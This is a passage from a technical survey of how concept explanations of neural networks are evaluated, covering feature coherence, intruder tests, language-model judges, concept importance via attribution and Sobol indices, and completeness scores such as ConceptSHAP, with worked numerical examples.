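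The researchers used four text collections totalling about 625,000 sentences. Two annotators looked at each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it came from a neuron, a random direction in activation space or a random draw. Both annotators found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets for neurons, 82 per cent for random directions and 14 per cent for randomly drawn sentences. Neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

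The result for random directions is the most damaging, because nobody would claim that BERT had learned a concept for each of them. Bolukbasi and colleagues' main explanation is that BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the far end of almost any direction will contain a group of similar sentences. Different text collections also occupy different regions of activation space.

A small example shows how this works. Take the direction $(1,1)$ and these average activations:

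| Collection | Topic | Activations | Dot product with $(1,1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quora | Songs | $(2,0)$ | 2 |
| Quora | Mathematics | $(0,1)$ | 1 |
| Wikipedia | Battles | $(0,2)$ | 2 |
| Wikipedia | Rivers | $(1,0)$ | 1 |

An analyst who used only Quora would say this direction represents songs, and one who used only Wikipedia would say it represents battles. Both would have coherent examples, but the direction represents neither topic.

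The annotators also contributed to the illusion. Some found about 0.6 patterns per direction and one found 1.6, which suggests that people differ in how readily they see patterns.

BERT has some directions with a consistent meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues counted how often common words occurred at different levels of each neuron's activation. Within a single collection of text, the frequency rose or fell steadily with activation for 23 to 30 per cent of neuron-word pairs. Most of these trends did not carry over to other text. Only 1.9 per cent of the pairs showed a steady trend in all four collections, though that is still far more than chance would produce.

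### Coherent features without training

Examples can also be coherent when the network has learned nothing. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* compares sparse autoencoders fitted to trained language models with ones fitted to copies with random weights. For each feature, a language model wrote a description from examples, then judged whether marked words in other passages activated the feature. The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in a model with 6.9 billion parameters and differed more in smaller models.

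A random network still produces similar activations each time it receives the same word, so an autoencoder can find a perfectly coherent feature for that word. The scores fell almost to chance when each occurrence of a word instead received a new random vector.

Trained and random networks did differ in how many words their features covered. If $q_t$ is the share of a feature's activation that falls on token $t$, the entropy

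$$H = -\sum_t q_t \log_2 q_t$$

is 0 for a feature that responds to a single token and 3 for one that responds equally to eight. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if features became more abstract. In the random models, it stayed low.

Nalagatla and colleagues found almost no concepts in random networks. Their minimum group size excludes features for single words, which helps explain why their control gave the opposite result from the previous one. Recognition of their 175 hand-defined concepts also depended on training. In Qwen 3.5-4B, the average score was 0.80 with trained weights and 0.61 with random ones, where 0.5 is chance. None of the 175 reached their threshold of 0.75 in the random version. They attribute the random version's 0.11 above chance to similarities between the words' input vectors, which random layers partly preserve.

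Researchers can also randomise the dictionary and leave the network intact. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does this for CLIP and compares images from several points in each feature's activation range. Some trained features in two of the four layers looked clearer than random ones, but many in the other two were ambiguous. The paper compared the images by eye, so it does not measure how large the difference is.

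### Harder examples and fairer baselines

Coherence still has value despite these problems, but it needs stricter tests. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend checking every interpretation on several data sets. An analyst who had described neuron 221 from Quora alone would have found the mistake by trying to predict which Wikipedia sentences activated it.

The examples should also come from the whole activation range. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) scores descriptions on randomly chosen text as well as on the strongest examples. Random text is a hard test for sparse features because they are rarely active in it. The paper also finds that individual units of the residual stream are no more interpretable than random directions, which it uses as a baseline.

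Paulo and Belrose build this idea into the intruder test by dividing a feature's activations into ten bands by strength and taking all four genuine examples from the same band. On text features from a small language model, people found 78 per cent of intruders when the examples came from the strongest bands, compared with 65 per cent overall. A third of the 56 features scored above 80 per cent, and one in seven scored below 30 per cent.

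They then used a weaker example of the same feature as the intruder. When the other examples came from the strongest band and the intruder from the weakest, Llama 3.1 70B found the intruder 51 per cent of the time, compared with the 20 per cent expected from guessing. If a feature meant the same thing at every strength, the model could have done no better than guessing. An analyst who reads only the strongest examples can therefore misjudge what a feature's weaker activations mean.

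### Language models as judges

A dictionary with tens of thousands of features is too large for human experiments, so researchers increasingly use language models in place of human participants. The best evidence that this works comes from the intruder test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores and people's scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 across the 56 features. The scores of two people who judged a smaller set had a correlation of 0.87.

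Claude generally scored features lower than people did, which suggests that it was not relying on patterns too obscure for people to see. However, the human judges were Paulo and Belrose themselves, and CRAFT's lay participants found fewer intruders than its experts, so Claude might agree less with the general public. The choice of model also matters, since the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B found only 27 per cent of intruders.

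Automated judging is less well established for images. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, adapted a method from language models:

1. The program divides each image into 16 squares, and a captioning model describes each square.
2. A language model reads the captions and activations for five images that strongly activate a feature, and proposes what the feature detects.
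3. It uses this description to predict the feature's activation in every square of ten other images, five of which activate the feature strongly and five chosen at random.
4. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

Testing the description on new images protects against explanations that fit only the examples they were based on. When the researchers shuffled the captions, the average score fell from 0.35 to about zero, so the judge was using the captions' content.

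The automated scores had a correlation of 0.62 with scores from 16 people, but the comparison used only 14 images and two features, "branches" and "water", and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87. The captions can also leave out visual details, so a low score might reflect a poor caption rather than an incoherent feature.

Chiaburu and colleagues also calculated other common measures for 27 combinations of autoencoder, vision model and data set. The autoencoders reconstructed activations well, but no average automated score exceeded 0.44. These scores did not correlate strongly with any of the other measures, including one designed to detect whether a feature represents a single concept. Researchers who choose different measures could therefore disagree about which autoencoder is most interpretable.

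Prediction tests are even harder to automate. In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) gave language models a description of a text classification task, example predictions and lists of words for each concept, then asked them to predict the classifier's answers for new texts. NMF ranked first among the methods for finding concepts, followed by sparse autoencoders and independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent directions. PCA ranked below giving no explanation. Three language models produced similar rankings, but Poché and colleagues acknowledge there is no proof that people would rank the methods the same way.

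Explanations made no clear difference when the judge could see the class names. A language model can often classify the text itself and assume that the classifier will agree. *ConSim* therefore also uses prompts that replace names such as "surgeon" with labels such as "Class_0". With these prompts, the explanations clearly helped.

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found problems with both versions. They chose test texts so that the classifier was wrong on half of them, so a judge who always gave the correct class would score 0.5. Given only the task description and class names, with no predictions or explanations, a language model scored above 0.7 on several data sets. It must therefore have matched at least 40 per cent of the classifier's mistakes. Adding explanations raised the scores only slightly for three of the four language models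 tested, and not for the fourth.

To test the version with hidden names, they invented an explanation whose only concepts were the class names. It explained the answer "surgeon" with the concept "surgeon", which reveals nothing about how the classifier works. It still beat every genuine method, because the judge could learn from it what "Class_0" meant. NMF may have done well in the original experiments partly for the same reason, if its word lists made the hidden classes easy to guess.

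Poché and colleagues recommend including this uninformative explanation as a baseline and using several language models as judges. They also suggest testing more of the classifier's mistakes, since a judge that merely knows the right answer will get those wrong.

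## Importance: whether the model uses a discovered concept

A network given a photograph of a St Bernard may represent the grass around the dog without using it to recognise the breed. Fel and colleagues use this example in their comparison of PCA, k-means and NMF. A grass concept could be coherent and help to reconstruct the activations, but still be unimportant because changing it barely affects the class score.

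How strongly a concept is present is a weak indicator of its importance. Heydari and colleagues deleted and inserted channels in their flood and car networks, using 100 validation images. Ranking the channels by activation predicted the effect on the output only slightly better than a random ranking. Rankings based on gradients or relevance, which depend on the output, predicted the effect better.

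### Changing a coefficient

To measure importance, Fel and colleagues pass the rebuilt activation $uV$ through the head and treat the coefficients as inputs:

$$y = g(uV)$$

Any attribution method that works on pixels then works on concepts too. The table gives the importance that five methods assign to concept $j$.

| Method | Importance of concept $j$ |
|---|---|
| Gradient | $\partial g(uV) / \partial u_j$ |
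| Gradient times input | $u_j \, \partial g(uV) / \partial u_j$ |
| Occlusion | The fall in $g(uV)$ when $u_j$ becomes zero |
| Integrated gradients | $u_j$ times the average gradient on a straight line from $0$ to $u$ |
| RISE | The average output when random masks weaken the other concepts but leave $u_j$ intact |

ACE and ICE use TCAV, which keeps only the sign of the gradient.

Suppose the head is linear, three concepts have coefficients $(3,1,2)$, and their weights for the class are $(1,4,0)$. The contributions are 3, 4 and 0, and with no bias the score is 7. The third concept is more strongly present than the second, but removing it doesn't change the score, as with the grass.

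The gradient is $(1,4,0)$ whatever the coefficients are, so it doesn't depend on how much of each concept the image contains. Its sign is positive for both of the first two concepts, so the sign doesn't distinguish between them. With a linear head, the sign is also the same in every image, so each concept's TCAV score is either 0 or 1.

### When either of two concepts is enough

Occlusion works well in that example, but it fails when either of two concepts is enough to produce the output. Suppose a network recognises a police van from either its lettering or its blue light, and the head outputs $\max(u_1, u_2)$. If both coefficients are 3, removing either concept alone leaves the output at 3. Occlusion therefore gives each concept an importance of zero, although removing both lowers the output to 0. Gradient times input has a similar problem. With coefficients of 3 and 2.9, it gives the first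 concept an importance of 3 and the second an importance of zero.

CRAFT handles such cases with total Sobol indices, which come from sensitivity analysis. The program multiplies each coefficient by a random number $m_j$ between 0 and 1 and records the output $Y = g((u \odot m)V)$, where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. It does this for many sets of random numbers. The index for concept $j$ is

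$$S_j^T = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{m_{\sim j}}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{m_j}(Y \mid m_{\sim j})\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

where $m_{\sim j}$ stands for all the random numbers except $m_j$. The numerator holds the other concepts at random levels, varies only concept $j$, and averages the resulting variance over those levels. A concept can therefore earn credit from the cases in which its substitute is weak.

In the police van example, $Y = 3\max(m_1, m_2)$ has a variance of 0.5. Varying only one of the two numbers produces a variance of 0.3 on average, so each concept has an index of $0.3/0.5 = 0.6$. Each concept accounts for 40% of the variance by itself, and their interaction accounts for the remaining 20%. The indices add up to more than 1 because both include the interaction. Shapley values, which ConceptSHAP uses, would also give the two concepts equal credit.

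In the linear example, the indices are 0.36, 0.64 and 0, proportional to the squares of the contributions. Squaring removes the sign, so a concept that lowers the score by 4 gets the same index as one that raises it by 4. An analyst who wants to know whether a concept counts for or against a class needs a second measure.

### Insertion and deletion curves

Researchers compare importance rankings by removing or restoring concepts in ranked order. A deletion curve shows the class score as they set the concepts' coefficients to zero, starting with the most important concept. An insertion curve starts with every coefficient at zero and shows the score as they restore the coefficients in the same order. A good ranking makes the deletion curve fall quickly and the insertion curve rise quickly. The area under each curve summarises how quickly it falls or rises.

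In the linear example, deleting concepts in order of contribution gives scores of 7, 3, 0 and 0. Deleting them in order of coefficient gives 7, 4, 4 and 0, because the grass-like concept comes second.

In the CRAFT paper, Fel and colleagues used these curves to compare Sobol indices with TCAV scores on a ResNet-50. They drew 100,000 random ImageNet images and repeated the test with five random seeds. Sobol indices gave steeper curves for both deletion and insertion, including when PCA or independent component analysis replaced NMF. This is good evidence that Sobol indices rank concepts better than TCAV. But TCAV is a weak baseline because it ignores the size of effects, and the test does not show that Sobol indices are better than other attribution methods.

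The curves can also compare dictionaries. *FACE* plots accuracy instead of the class score and reports the area under the insertion curve and the area above the deletion curve, so higher is better for both. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* uses the same two measures to test a method called LAD. In LAD, a language model proposes concept names for each class, and CLIP estimates a map of where each concept occurs. These maps serve as a fixed $U$, so LAD learns only $V$. Both studies used ResNet-34 on ImageNet, the first with 10 classes and the second with 500.

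| Method | Insertion, 10 classes | Deletion, 10 classes | Insertion, 500 classes | Deletion, 500 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICE | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.91 | 0.55 |
| CRAFT | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| FACE | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| LAD | – | – | 0.97 | 0.90 |

All the methods do well on insertion, so a few concepts are usually enough to restore the prediction. The methods differ more on deletion. After the top ICE concepts are removed, the remaining ones often still support the right class.

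A dictionary can get a high deletion score by concentrating the evidence in a few concepts, so a high score does not prove that the dictionary matches the network's own concepts. Of the three methods in the first study, FACE had the most concentrated importance scores, and the study did not test whether people could understand FACE's concepts.

### Why four methods tie at the last layer

Fel and colleagues prove that gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE all give the best possible insertion and deletion curves when the concepts come from the penultimate layer. These methods are optimal there because the class score is a sum, as in ICE, with one term $u_j \, (v_j \cdot w)$ for each concept.

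Removing concept $j$ removes only its own term, whichever other concepts are present, and the gradient is constant. Occlusion, gradient times input and integrated gradients therefore all equal that term. In the linear example, RISE gives 5, 5.5 and 3.5, which ranks the concepts in the same order as their contributions of 3, 4 and 0.

The best set of $n$ concepts to delete is then the $n$ with the largest terms, so one ordering is optimal at every step. The same four methods are also optimal on a third test, which deletes random sets of concepts and correlates the fall in the score with the sets' total importance.

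Without linearity, there may be no deletion order that is best at every step. Suppose the score is $\max(u_1,u_2) + u_3$ and the coefficients are $(3,3,1)$, for a total of 4. The best single concept to delete is the third, which lowers the score to 3. The best pair to delete is the first two, which lowers it to 1. A deletion curve that starts with the third concept therefore cannot reach 1 at the second step.

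The theorem doesn't cover the plain gradient or Sobol indices. Deleting concepts in the order of their Sobol indices could remove a strongly negative concept early, which would raise the class score. The theorem also applies to the class score but not to accuracy, because deleting a concept that supports two classes equally lowers both scores without changing which is higher.

The proof holds for any dictionary, including a random one, so it establishes how to rank concepts at the last layer but not whether those concepts are worth ranking. The ranking is less certain at earlier layers. When Fel and colleagues tested eight attribution methods on successive blocks of ResNet-50, the results generally improved towards the output. An analyst who uses an earlier layer to separate wheels from asphalt may therefore get a less reliable estimate of how much each concept matters.

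### Removing and stitching ACE's concepts

Ghorbani and colleagues tested ACE's concepts by editing photographs, because ACE does not reconstruct activations. They took 1,000 validation images from their 100 classes, cut them into segments, and assigned each segment to the nearest concept. Removing the five most important concepts made the network misclassify more than 80 per cent of the images it had classified correctly. Keeping only those five appears to have preserved about 80 per cent of the original accuracy.

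They also removed concepts in random and reverse order. These controls match the number of concepts removed but not the image area. If the top concepts tend to cover the main object, removing them may also destroy more of the image. A control that removed equally large regions would show how much of the fall comes from the concepts themselves.

In a second test, Ghorbani and colleagues checked whether the network could recognise a class from its concepts without their usual arrangement. They placed examples of a class's four most important concepts at random positions on a blank image, and made 100 such images per class. The network classified more than 80 per cent of the images correctly for 20 classes, and more than 40 per cent for over half of the classes. Chance is 0.1 per cent with 1,000 classes (the paper misprints this as 0.001 per cent).

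The network predicted "zebra" from patches of zebra skin alone and "basketball" from basketball jerseys alone. This is strong evidence that, for some classes, it needs neither the object's shape nor its surroundings. The network may still use shape in ordinary photographs, where shape and texture usually indicate the same class.

### Edits that resemble no real input

A photograph with holes in it, or a few patches on a blank background, is unlike anything in the training data. The prediction may change because the network has lost a concept or because the image is strange. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) describes several remedies from earlier work and adds its own:

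- ROAR retrains the network on images from which the content is missing.
- ROAD fills the gap with estimated pixels, because the shape of a hole can itself reveal the class. A round hole where a tyre used to be still suggests a tyre.
- The paper's own method generates a new version of the input without the content, and compares the result with random deletions of the same number of items.

Retraining avoids the strange images, but it tests whether a new network could perform well without the content, when the analyst wanted to know whether the existing network uses it.

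Editing activations, like editing pixels, can produce unnatural activations. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, examined three common types of intervention, including replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions. In each case, the resulting activations differed measurably from natural ones.

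Even exchanging values between two real activations can produce an unnatural one. Suppose all real activations lie on or inside the unit circle, and two of them are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. Combining the first value of $(1,0)$ with the second value of $(0,1)$ gives $(1,1)$, which lies outside the circle.

Such an edit is harmless if the unnatural part of the change has no effect on the next layer's output. A linear head is also safe in one respect, because a given change to its input has the same effect on its score whatever the input was before the change.

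With a non-linear head, an edit can produce the expected result for the wrong reason. Grant and colleagues build a small network in which one hidden unit computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a_1 + a_2 - a_3 - a_4)$. Class A has the activations $(1,0,1,0)$ and $(0,1,1,0)$, and class B has $(0,0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1,1)$. The unit outputs zero for all four.

Suppose a researcher tries to turn B into A by adding the difference between the two class averages, $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$. The first B activation becomes $(0.5, 0.5, 1, -0.5)$, and the unit outputs 0.5. The network then predicts A, as expected, but only because of a unit that never responds to a natural input. When Grant and colleagues moved the edited activation to the nearest mixture of real A activations, the unit no longer activated and the edit no longer changed the prediction.

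An edit can also look harmless in one context and alter the output in another. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far edited activations lie from natural ones and repeating edits in different contexts. In a language model, they also reduced this distance by adding a penalty when training the intervention, without making the intervention less accurate. A smaller distance lowers but doesn't eliminate the risk of activating such hidden pathways.

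### The rebuilt activation and the original

Concept attribution through $g(uV)$ explains what the head does with the reconstruction, which can differ from what it does with the original activations. *FACE* tested this on images that a ResNet-34 had classified correctly. When the head received CRAFT's reconstructions instead, accuracy for the class "train" fell to 40 per cent.

A reconstruction with a small error can still change the model's predictions. On ImageNet, ICE had the lowest squared error, at 0.30, compared with 0.45 for CRAFT and 0.50 for FACE. Yet its reconstructions changed the predicted probabilities the most. The KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, was 0.36 for ICE, 0.24 for CRAFT and 0.22 for FACE. The head may be very sensitive to a small error. For example, if a channel has a weight of 50, an error of 0.1 in that channel shifts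 the score by 5.

With a linear head, removing a concept lowers the output by the same amount for the original activation and its reconstruction, but with a non-linear head the effects can differ. Suppose the output is $\mathrm{ReLU}(s - 5)$, where $s$ is 8 for the original activation but only 5 for the reconstruction. Removing a concept that contributes 3 to $s$ lowers the original output from 3 to 0. The reconstruction's output is already 0, so removing the concept doesn't change it, and the concept would appear not to matter.

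Stevens and colleagues avoid this by adding the reconstruction error back after an edit. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) does the equivalent by subtracting only the chosen features' contributions from the original activation. But part of the concept may remain in the error and still influence the output, so a small effect is weak evidence that the network does not use the concept.

Importance also depends on how the dictionary divides the evidence. For "rabbit", CRAFT's most important concept looked like the head and FACE's looked like body fur, although both came from the same network. For "gray hair", the top concept appeared to be hair for CRAFT, the forehead for ICE and facial features for FACE. FACE's predictions match the network's more closely, which is a reason to trust its ranking more, but that does not make its dictionary the only correct one.

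### One score for a whole class

ACE and CRAFT give each concept one importance score for the class, which can hide concepts that matter a lot in a few images. Suppose a watermark appears in one photograph in 20 and adds 10 points to the class score there. Its average contribution is 0.5 points, so it ranks below a concept that adds 1 point in every photograph, even though the watermark may determine the prediction whenever it appears.

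Concept attribution gives a score for each image, so an analyst can look for such cases before averaging the scores. This matters most for the network's mistakes, because the concepts that usually identify a class may have little to do with why the network assigned an unusual image to it.

### Predicting the effect of an edit

The most convincing test is to predict what an edit will do and then make the edit, as Stevens and colleagues did with the feature for blue feathers. Other recent tests measure average effects or count how often a prediction is right.

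*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compares the predicted and actual effects of removing single features from GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. Gradient-based predictions got the direction of the effect right far more often than probe-based ones. This makes sense because a probe shows only that information is present, while the gradient measures how the output responds. The gap is a strong reason not to assume that features chosen for how well they predict a label also drive the model's behaviour.

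*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a less encouraging result than the bird examples. Suppressing each of eight selected features throughout the image lowered the correct class's score by an average of 0.098. Suppressing random features had almost no effect, so the selected ones mattered, but none of these edits changed the predicted class. The paper concludes that the evidence is spread over many features and positions. As in the police van example, testing one concept at a time could miss what several contribute together, so editing groups of features would be a useful next step.

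*Why Fake?* (2026) changes all the concepts at once in a detector of faked images. Its method, called concept cloning, splits each activation into a neutral base and a set of concept coefficients, then combines the base from one image with the coefficients from another. If the coefficients drive the decision, the new prediction should match the prediction for the image that supplied them. The paper reports that predictions changed as expected. It also corrected misclassifications by adding or removing particular concepts.

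Cloning uses coefficients that occur together in a real image, which is more realistic than setting them to zero. But the base comes from a different image, so the combination may be as unnatural as the point $(1,1)$ outside the circle. Because cloning replaces every coefficient, it can show that the concepts jointly control the prediction, but not which of them the detector relied on.

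## Completeness: whether the concepts suffice to explain the prediction

A set of concepts is complete if together they contain enough information to recover the network's output. An analyst may find several concepts that each affect a prediction and still miss the one that matters most. In photographs of police vans, the tyres and the blue light may both raise the class score, while most of the evidence comes from lettering that the method did not find. Measuring the importance of each discovered concept would not reveal this gap.

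### The completeness score

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a score for this. They describe each input only by its concept scores. For every part of the input, such as an image patch, they take the dot product of its activation with each concept vector, set values below a threshold to zero, and rescale the results to length one. Call the full list of scores $s(x)$. A mapping $r$ turns this list back into activations, which the network's original head $g$ then classifies. The completeness score is

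$$\eta = \frac{\max_r \mathrm{acc}\big(g(r(s(x)))\big) - \mathrm{acc}_{\text{chance}}}{\mathrm{acc}\big(f(x)\big) - \mathrm{acc}_{\text{chance}}}$$

where acc is the accuracy on labelled data. Suppose a network sorts images into ten equally common classes with 90 per cent accuracy, and the best mapping reaches 70 per cent from the concept scores alone. Guessing would give 10 per cent, so the completeness is $(0.7-0.1)/(0.9-0.1) = 0.75$.

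Nobody can try every possible mapping, so Yeh and colleagues train a small neural network with 500 hidden units to serve as the mapping. If the training goes badly, the score will be too low. They keep the original head so that the score depends on the network under study and only the mapping needs training.

### Concepts that are useless alone

Yeh and colleagues use the exclusive-or function (XOR) to show why concepts need to be judged together. Suppose the input has $m$ features, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the network outputs 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The full set of features determines the output, so it has a completeness of 1. If even one feature is unknown, we can only guess the output, because that feature decides whether the count is odd or even. Every smaller set therefore has a completeness of 0.

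TCAV can miss such concepts. With two features, a smooth version of the function is $u_1 + u_2 - 2u_1u_2$, and its derivative with respect to $u_1$ is $1 - 2u_2$. This is positive when the second feature is 0 and negative when it is 1. Among inputs with an output of 1, the two cases are equally common, so the TCAV score is 0.5, which in TCAV means no effect.

To divide the credit for completeness among the concepts, Yeh and colleagues use Shapley values and call the result ConceptSHAP. If $C$ is the full set of $m$ concepts, the value of concept $j$ is

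$$\varphi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq C \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(m-|S|-1)!}{m!}\,\big[\eta(S \cup \{j\}) - \eta(S)\big]$$

This is the average increase in completeness from adding concept $j$ to the concepts before it, over all possible orders. With two XOR concepts, the first one added increases completeness by 0 and the second by 1. Each concept comes second in half of the orders, so each has a value of one half.

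ConceptSHAP's values add up to the completeness of the full set of concepts. Concepts that always contribute equally get equal values, and a concept that never adds anything gets zero. No other way of dividing the credit has these properties and also satisfies a condition on sums of scores. ConceptSHAP divides up accuracy on a whole data set, whereas CRAFT's Sobol indices divide up the variance of an output.

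ConceptSHAP can't distinguish concepts that work only together from concepts that duplicate each other. If two concepts give full completeness together but none alone, the first one added contributes 0 and the second contributes 1, so averaging over both orders gives each a value of one half. If the two are duplicates and either gives full completeness alone, the first contributes 1 and the second 0, so each value is again one half. An analyst can tell the two cases apart by computing the completeness of each concept alone.

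### Training concepts for completeness

ACE, ICE and CRAFT find their concepts without running the head. Yeh and colleagues instead adjust the concept vectors and the mapping together so that the frozen head gives the correct label as high a probability as possible. This alone could produce directions that mean nothing to people, so they also maximise

$$\lambda_1 \frac{1}{mK} \sum_{j} \sum_{a \in T_j} a \cdot v_j \;-\; \lambda_2 \frac{1}{m(m-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} v_i \cdot v_j$$

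where $T_j$ contains the activations of the $K$ training patches nearest to concept $j$. The first term pulls each concept vector towards its nearest patches, which should make the examples look alike. The second pushes different concept vectors apart. The number $K$ is half the average number of images in a class, and the weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ control how strongly the terms count against accuracy.

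The method uses class labels but needs no concept labels. It learns one set of concepts for all classes, so classes can share them.

### Shapes, animals and film reviews

To test the method against a known answer, Yeh and colleagues drew images containing up to 15 kinds of shape in random colours and positions. A network predicted the answers to 15 yes-or-no questions about each image, and the correct answers depended on only five of the shapes. One question was whether exactly one of two particular shapes was present.

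Each method then had to find five concepts. Twenty graduate students looked at the ten nearest patches for each concept and picked the shape that the patches had in common. Each student judged two methods, so eight students judged each method.

| Method | Relevant shapes recovered, out of 5 | Answers agreeing with the most common one, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Yeh and colleagues | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| PCA | 3.9 | 4.4 |
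| K-means | 3.8 | 4.8 |
| ACE, with patches | 3.0 | 4.6 |

A set of concepts can be fairly coherent and still incomplete. The students mostly agreed about what ACE's concepts showed, but recovered only three of the five relevant shapes from them. ACE had found some shapes more than once. One of K-means's concepts showed an irrelevant shape, and one of PCA's showed two shapes in all ten patches.

The experiment is good evidence for using the head during discovery. It also suits the method well, because ten of the shapes are common in the images but irrelevant to the labels, and methods that use only activations have little information about which shapes matter. The researchers also set the number of concepts to the number of relevant shapes, which an analyst wouldn't know for a real network.

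The experiment on photographs used an Inception-V3 network that recognised 50 kinds of animal with 90 per cent accuracy. Although the training penalised similarity between concepts, 17 of the 70 it produced were near-duplicates and were removed, leaving 53. These included a grass texture that mattered for squirrels, rabbits and bobcats, and an oval head with large round eyes, shared by rabbits, squirrels and weasels. Others looked like sky or ocean, sandy ground and grey road, so the set also held information about the animals' surroundings.

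Their concepts had the highest completeness of all the methods on both the shapes and the animals. This is unsurprising, because the other methods do not train for completeness. Their method scored much lower without the completeness objective, which confirms that this objective was responsible for the higher completeness.

On film reviews, four concepts were enough for a completeness of 0.97. The classifier labelled reviews as positive or negative with 90 per cent accuracy, so this completeness corresponds to 88.8 per cent accuracy from the concept scores. Each concept was a direction that responded to certain ten-word stretches of text. To test the concepts' effect, the researchers added five typical stretches for one concept to the end of every test review. Before these additions, the average prediction was 0.516, where 1 is positive.

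| Concept, judging by its examples | ConceptSHAP | Average prediction after adding text |
|---|---|---|
| Direct criticism, such as "worst" and "awful" | 0.280 | 0.103 |
| Milder negativity, such as "not" and "even" | 0.306 | 0.364 |
| Plot and characters, mildly positive | 0.174 | 0.594 |
| Strong praise, such as "excellent" | 0.141 | 0.678 |

Direct criticism moved the prediction most, but milder negativity had a higher ConceptSHAP value. Yeh and colleagues suggest that the milder concept helps with reviews that contain no blunt criticism. This is plausible, and it shows that a concept's contribution to completeness differs from the strength of its effect. (The four values add up to 0.90 instead of 0.97, perhaps because of how the researchers estimated them.)

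The added text shows that the classifier responds to the kind of language each concept represents. But almost any sentiment classifier would respond to "awful", so this does not show that the network uses these four concepts in particular. A completeness of 0.97 is also easier to reach with two classes than with 50. If the head is linear, the single direction that separates positive from negative reviews is enough to make the prediction, and calling that direction "positive review" explains very little.

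### What a flexible mapping can extract

The biggest weakness of the completeness score is that the mapping $r$ is so loosely constrained. A later review, *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022), recommends a flexible class of functions such as deep networks. A flexible enough mapping could predict the class from the concept scores by itself, then output any activation that the original head assigns to that class. The completeness score would then measure only how well the concept scores predict the label, even though the activation still passes through the head.

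A set of random directions can also be complete. For a layer with 2,048 channels, the dot products with 2,048 random directions almost always determine the activation exactly, because they give as many independent equations as there are unknowns. Without the threshold and rescaling, these dot products would therefore contain everything the head uses, even though the directions are meaningless. A completeness score means little unless the set of concepts is small and the concepts are coherent.

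Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that a network's scores for even two irrelevant concepts can carry useful information. They removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digits and trained a network to score how likely each remaining digit was to be a 4 or a 5, so the correct answer was always no. A second network used only these two scores to predict whether the digit was odd or even. It was right 69 per cent of the time, although the true concept labels would have allowed only 50 per cent.

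The scores showed how much each digit resembled a 4 or a 5, so they contained some information about its shape. Mahinpei and colleagues call this information leakage. They also found it with concepts defined by random boundaries, and it grew with the number of concepts. They studied networks trained on named concepts, but leakage can also occur with discovered concepts, because their scores are also continuous numbers that can carry more information than the concepts' names suggest.

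Researchers disagree about how harmful leakage is. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that networks built around named concepts often need some of it, because real sets of concepts are usually incomplete. A model without the concept "scales", for example, will struggle to recognise reptiles unless the information reaches it some other way. In that setting, a complete set is one for which

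$$I(Y; X \mid C) \approx 0$$

meaning that once the concepts $C$ are known, the input $X$ provides almost no further information about the label $Y$.

That defence of leakage is reasonable for a model meant to be accurate, but it doesn't help an analyst who wants to know whether a list of concepts explains a prediction, since leakage raises the completeness score without making the explanation any clearer. One check is to replace each concept score with a yes or a no. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest that if the continuous scores predict the label better than the yes-or-no versions, the concepts may be irrelevant to the task or need refining. It would also be useful to compare the concepts' completeness with that of an equal number of random directions.

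### Matching the labels or matching the network

The completeness score compares the answers recovered from the concepts with the correct labels, although the aim is to explain the network's predictions. Kůr and colleagues point out this difference, which matters whenever the network makes mistakes. If the network and the concept-based classifier are both 90 per cent accurate but make mistakes on different images, the completeness score is 1 even though they disagree on 20 per cent of the images.

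Concepts can predict the labels better than the network does. *GCExplainer* (2021) clusters the activations of networks that classify graphs, which are sets of points joined by links. For a data set of online discussions, it reports a completeness of 0.967 and a network accuracy of 0.899. Its completeness scores appear to be plain accuracies. If both figures come from the same graphs, then for at least 6.8 per cent of those graphs the concepts led to the right answer and the network got it wrong. The concepts describe the data well, but they can't faithfully explain those mistakes. Comparing the answers recovered from the concepts with the network's outputs, rather than with the true labels, would avoid the problem.

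### Complete sets that the network does not use

Even if the concepts predicted the network's outputs perfectly, this would show only correlation. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) shows this for a single yes-or-no concept and a yes-or-no prediction, where the accuracy term in the score becomes a simple average. Suppose 40 per cent of reviews contain praise, and the network calls 90 per cent of those positive but only 20 per cent of the rest. Guessing "positive" when there is praise and "negative" otherwise works best, and matches the network in $0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.8 = 84$ per cent of cases. The calculation doesn't involve adding or removing praise to see how the network's output changes.

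Suppose all police vans have both blue lights and lettering, no other vehicle has either, and the network relies only on the lettering. A concept for blue lights would then be enough to predict every "police van" answer, even though removing it would not change any of the network's answers.

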